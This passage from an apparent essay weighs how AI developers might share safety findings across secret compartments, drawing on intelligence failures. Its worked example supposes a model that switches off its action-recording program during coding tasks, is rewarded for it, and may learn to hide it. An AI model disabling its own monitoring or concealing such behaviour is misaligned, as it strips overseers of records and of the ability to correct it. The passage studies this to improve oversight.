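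He wants companies to publish what their best systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. He does not want companies to publish the models' weights. His proposal would certainly bring in more critics, but with that many users, some would probably look for ways to misuse the models.

An AI developer can reasonably apply need-to-know to some information and need-to-share to the rest. Most employees don't need to know how a model was trained, but many might need to know that it misbehaved. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies share test results and rules on internal use with selected people inside and outside the company.

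The RAND study's example shows how compartments could block this kind of sharing. A researcher called Dr. Chen wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on the choice of data. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third level, she gets a summary without the secret details. At the fifth, she gets a summary through an administrative office and doesn't know who works on the recipe. Unlike Dr. Chen, someone looking for signs of danger often won't know what to ask for.

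At the third level, the monitoring system also treats requests to several compartments as a possible sign of theft, so a safety researcher trying to combine evidence from different teams would look much like a spy.

### One worrying result, five devices

Suppose a team training a new model notices that in 3 percent of coding tasks the model switches off the program that records its actions. These attempts scored well, so the training rewarded them. The team changes the scoring in a way the company considers secret, the rate falls to 0.2 percent, and the team marks the problem as solved. But the model will soon do 50,000 tasks a day for the company's staff. At that rate, about 100 tasks a day would be missing from the records the security team relies on.

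From a **shareable summary**, the security team would learn that the model sometimes disables its records, but not how the scoring had been changed. They could then move the recording program somewhere the model cannot reach. The summary would reveal that the company had a problem and might hint at its method. Without the omitted details, readers could not judge whether the new scoring had removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it.

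Each entry in a searchable record would list the model's version, the words "disabled recording" and a person to contact. An investigator who later found a gap in recording could search for it and learn that another team had seen the same thing. But a spy could use the entries to decide what to steal, and an entry helps only if someone searches for it or gets an automatic alert.

With **attached caveats**, a report that a problem was "solved" would include a note that the team had tested the fix in one training run and had not checked whether the model was hiding the behaviour. An executive deciding on a launch would see the same note as the team. This would reveal few technical secrets, but a company's lawyers may dislike it because, after an accident, the note would prove that somebody had doubts.

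An **audit trail** would show who had read the result. If the rate later turned out to be 2 percent, the team could send a correction to everyone who had relied on the lower figure. The company could also use the log to find a leaker, or to pressure an employee who had read widely for good reasons. It would need to decide beforehand that reading safety findings as part of one's job was not suspicious.

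A **case owner** could order a second test, require the security team to fix the recording program, and keep the model out of internal use until both were finished. The owner would need access to several compartments, which would make them an excellent target for a spy. The strictest level in the RAND study keeps staff on the most sensitive work inside a single compartment, so a company at that level would have to make an exception for the case owner.

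Intelligence agencies have tried versions of all five, with uneven results.

| Device | Evidence from intelligence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shareable summary | The watchlist lets police and visa officers identify a suspect without seeing the secret reports about him | FBI headquarters' summary of the Moussaoui case left out the fear of a hijacking |
| Searchable record | When FBI staff finally searched, they found reports on flight schools going back to 1983 | Hardly anyone had searched before the attacks, and the government never finished its shared system |
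| Attached caveats | A warning sent separately from a fabricator's report did not keep his claims out of Powell's speech | CIA analysts knew most of the doubts about Curveball and still believed him |
| Audit trail | Manning copied files without setting off an alert | Supervisors caught Teixeira looking at intelligence, and his leaks continued |
| Case owner | Nobody was in charge of finding Mihdhar, and after the Christmas Day attempt a special group took over fragmentary leads | Investigators mostly studied cases without an owner |

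The evidence is strongest for the shareable summary, because of the watchlist. For attached caveats and audit trails, the evidence mainly shows that their absence did harm. It is weakest for a searchable record, at least one without automatic alerts.

The lack of a case owner comes up in so many of the failures that it is hard to dismiss, even though investigators rarely studied cases that had one. But an owner at an AI developer would have narrower authority than one in the government. With the chief executive's support, an owner could stop a test at their own company but could not make a rival look for the same fault.
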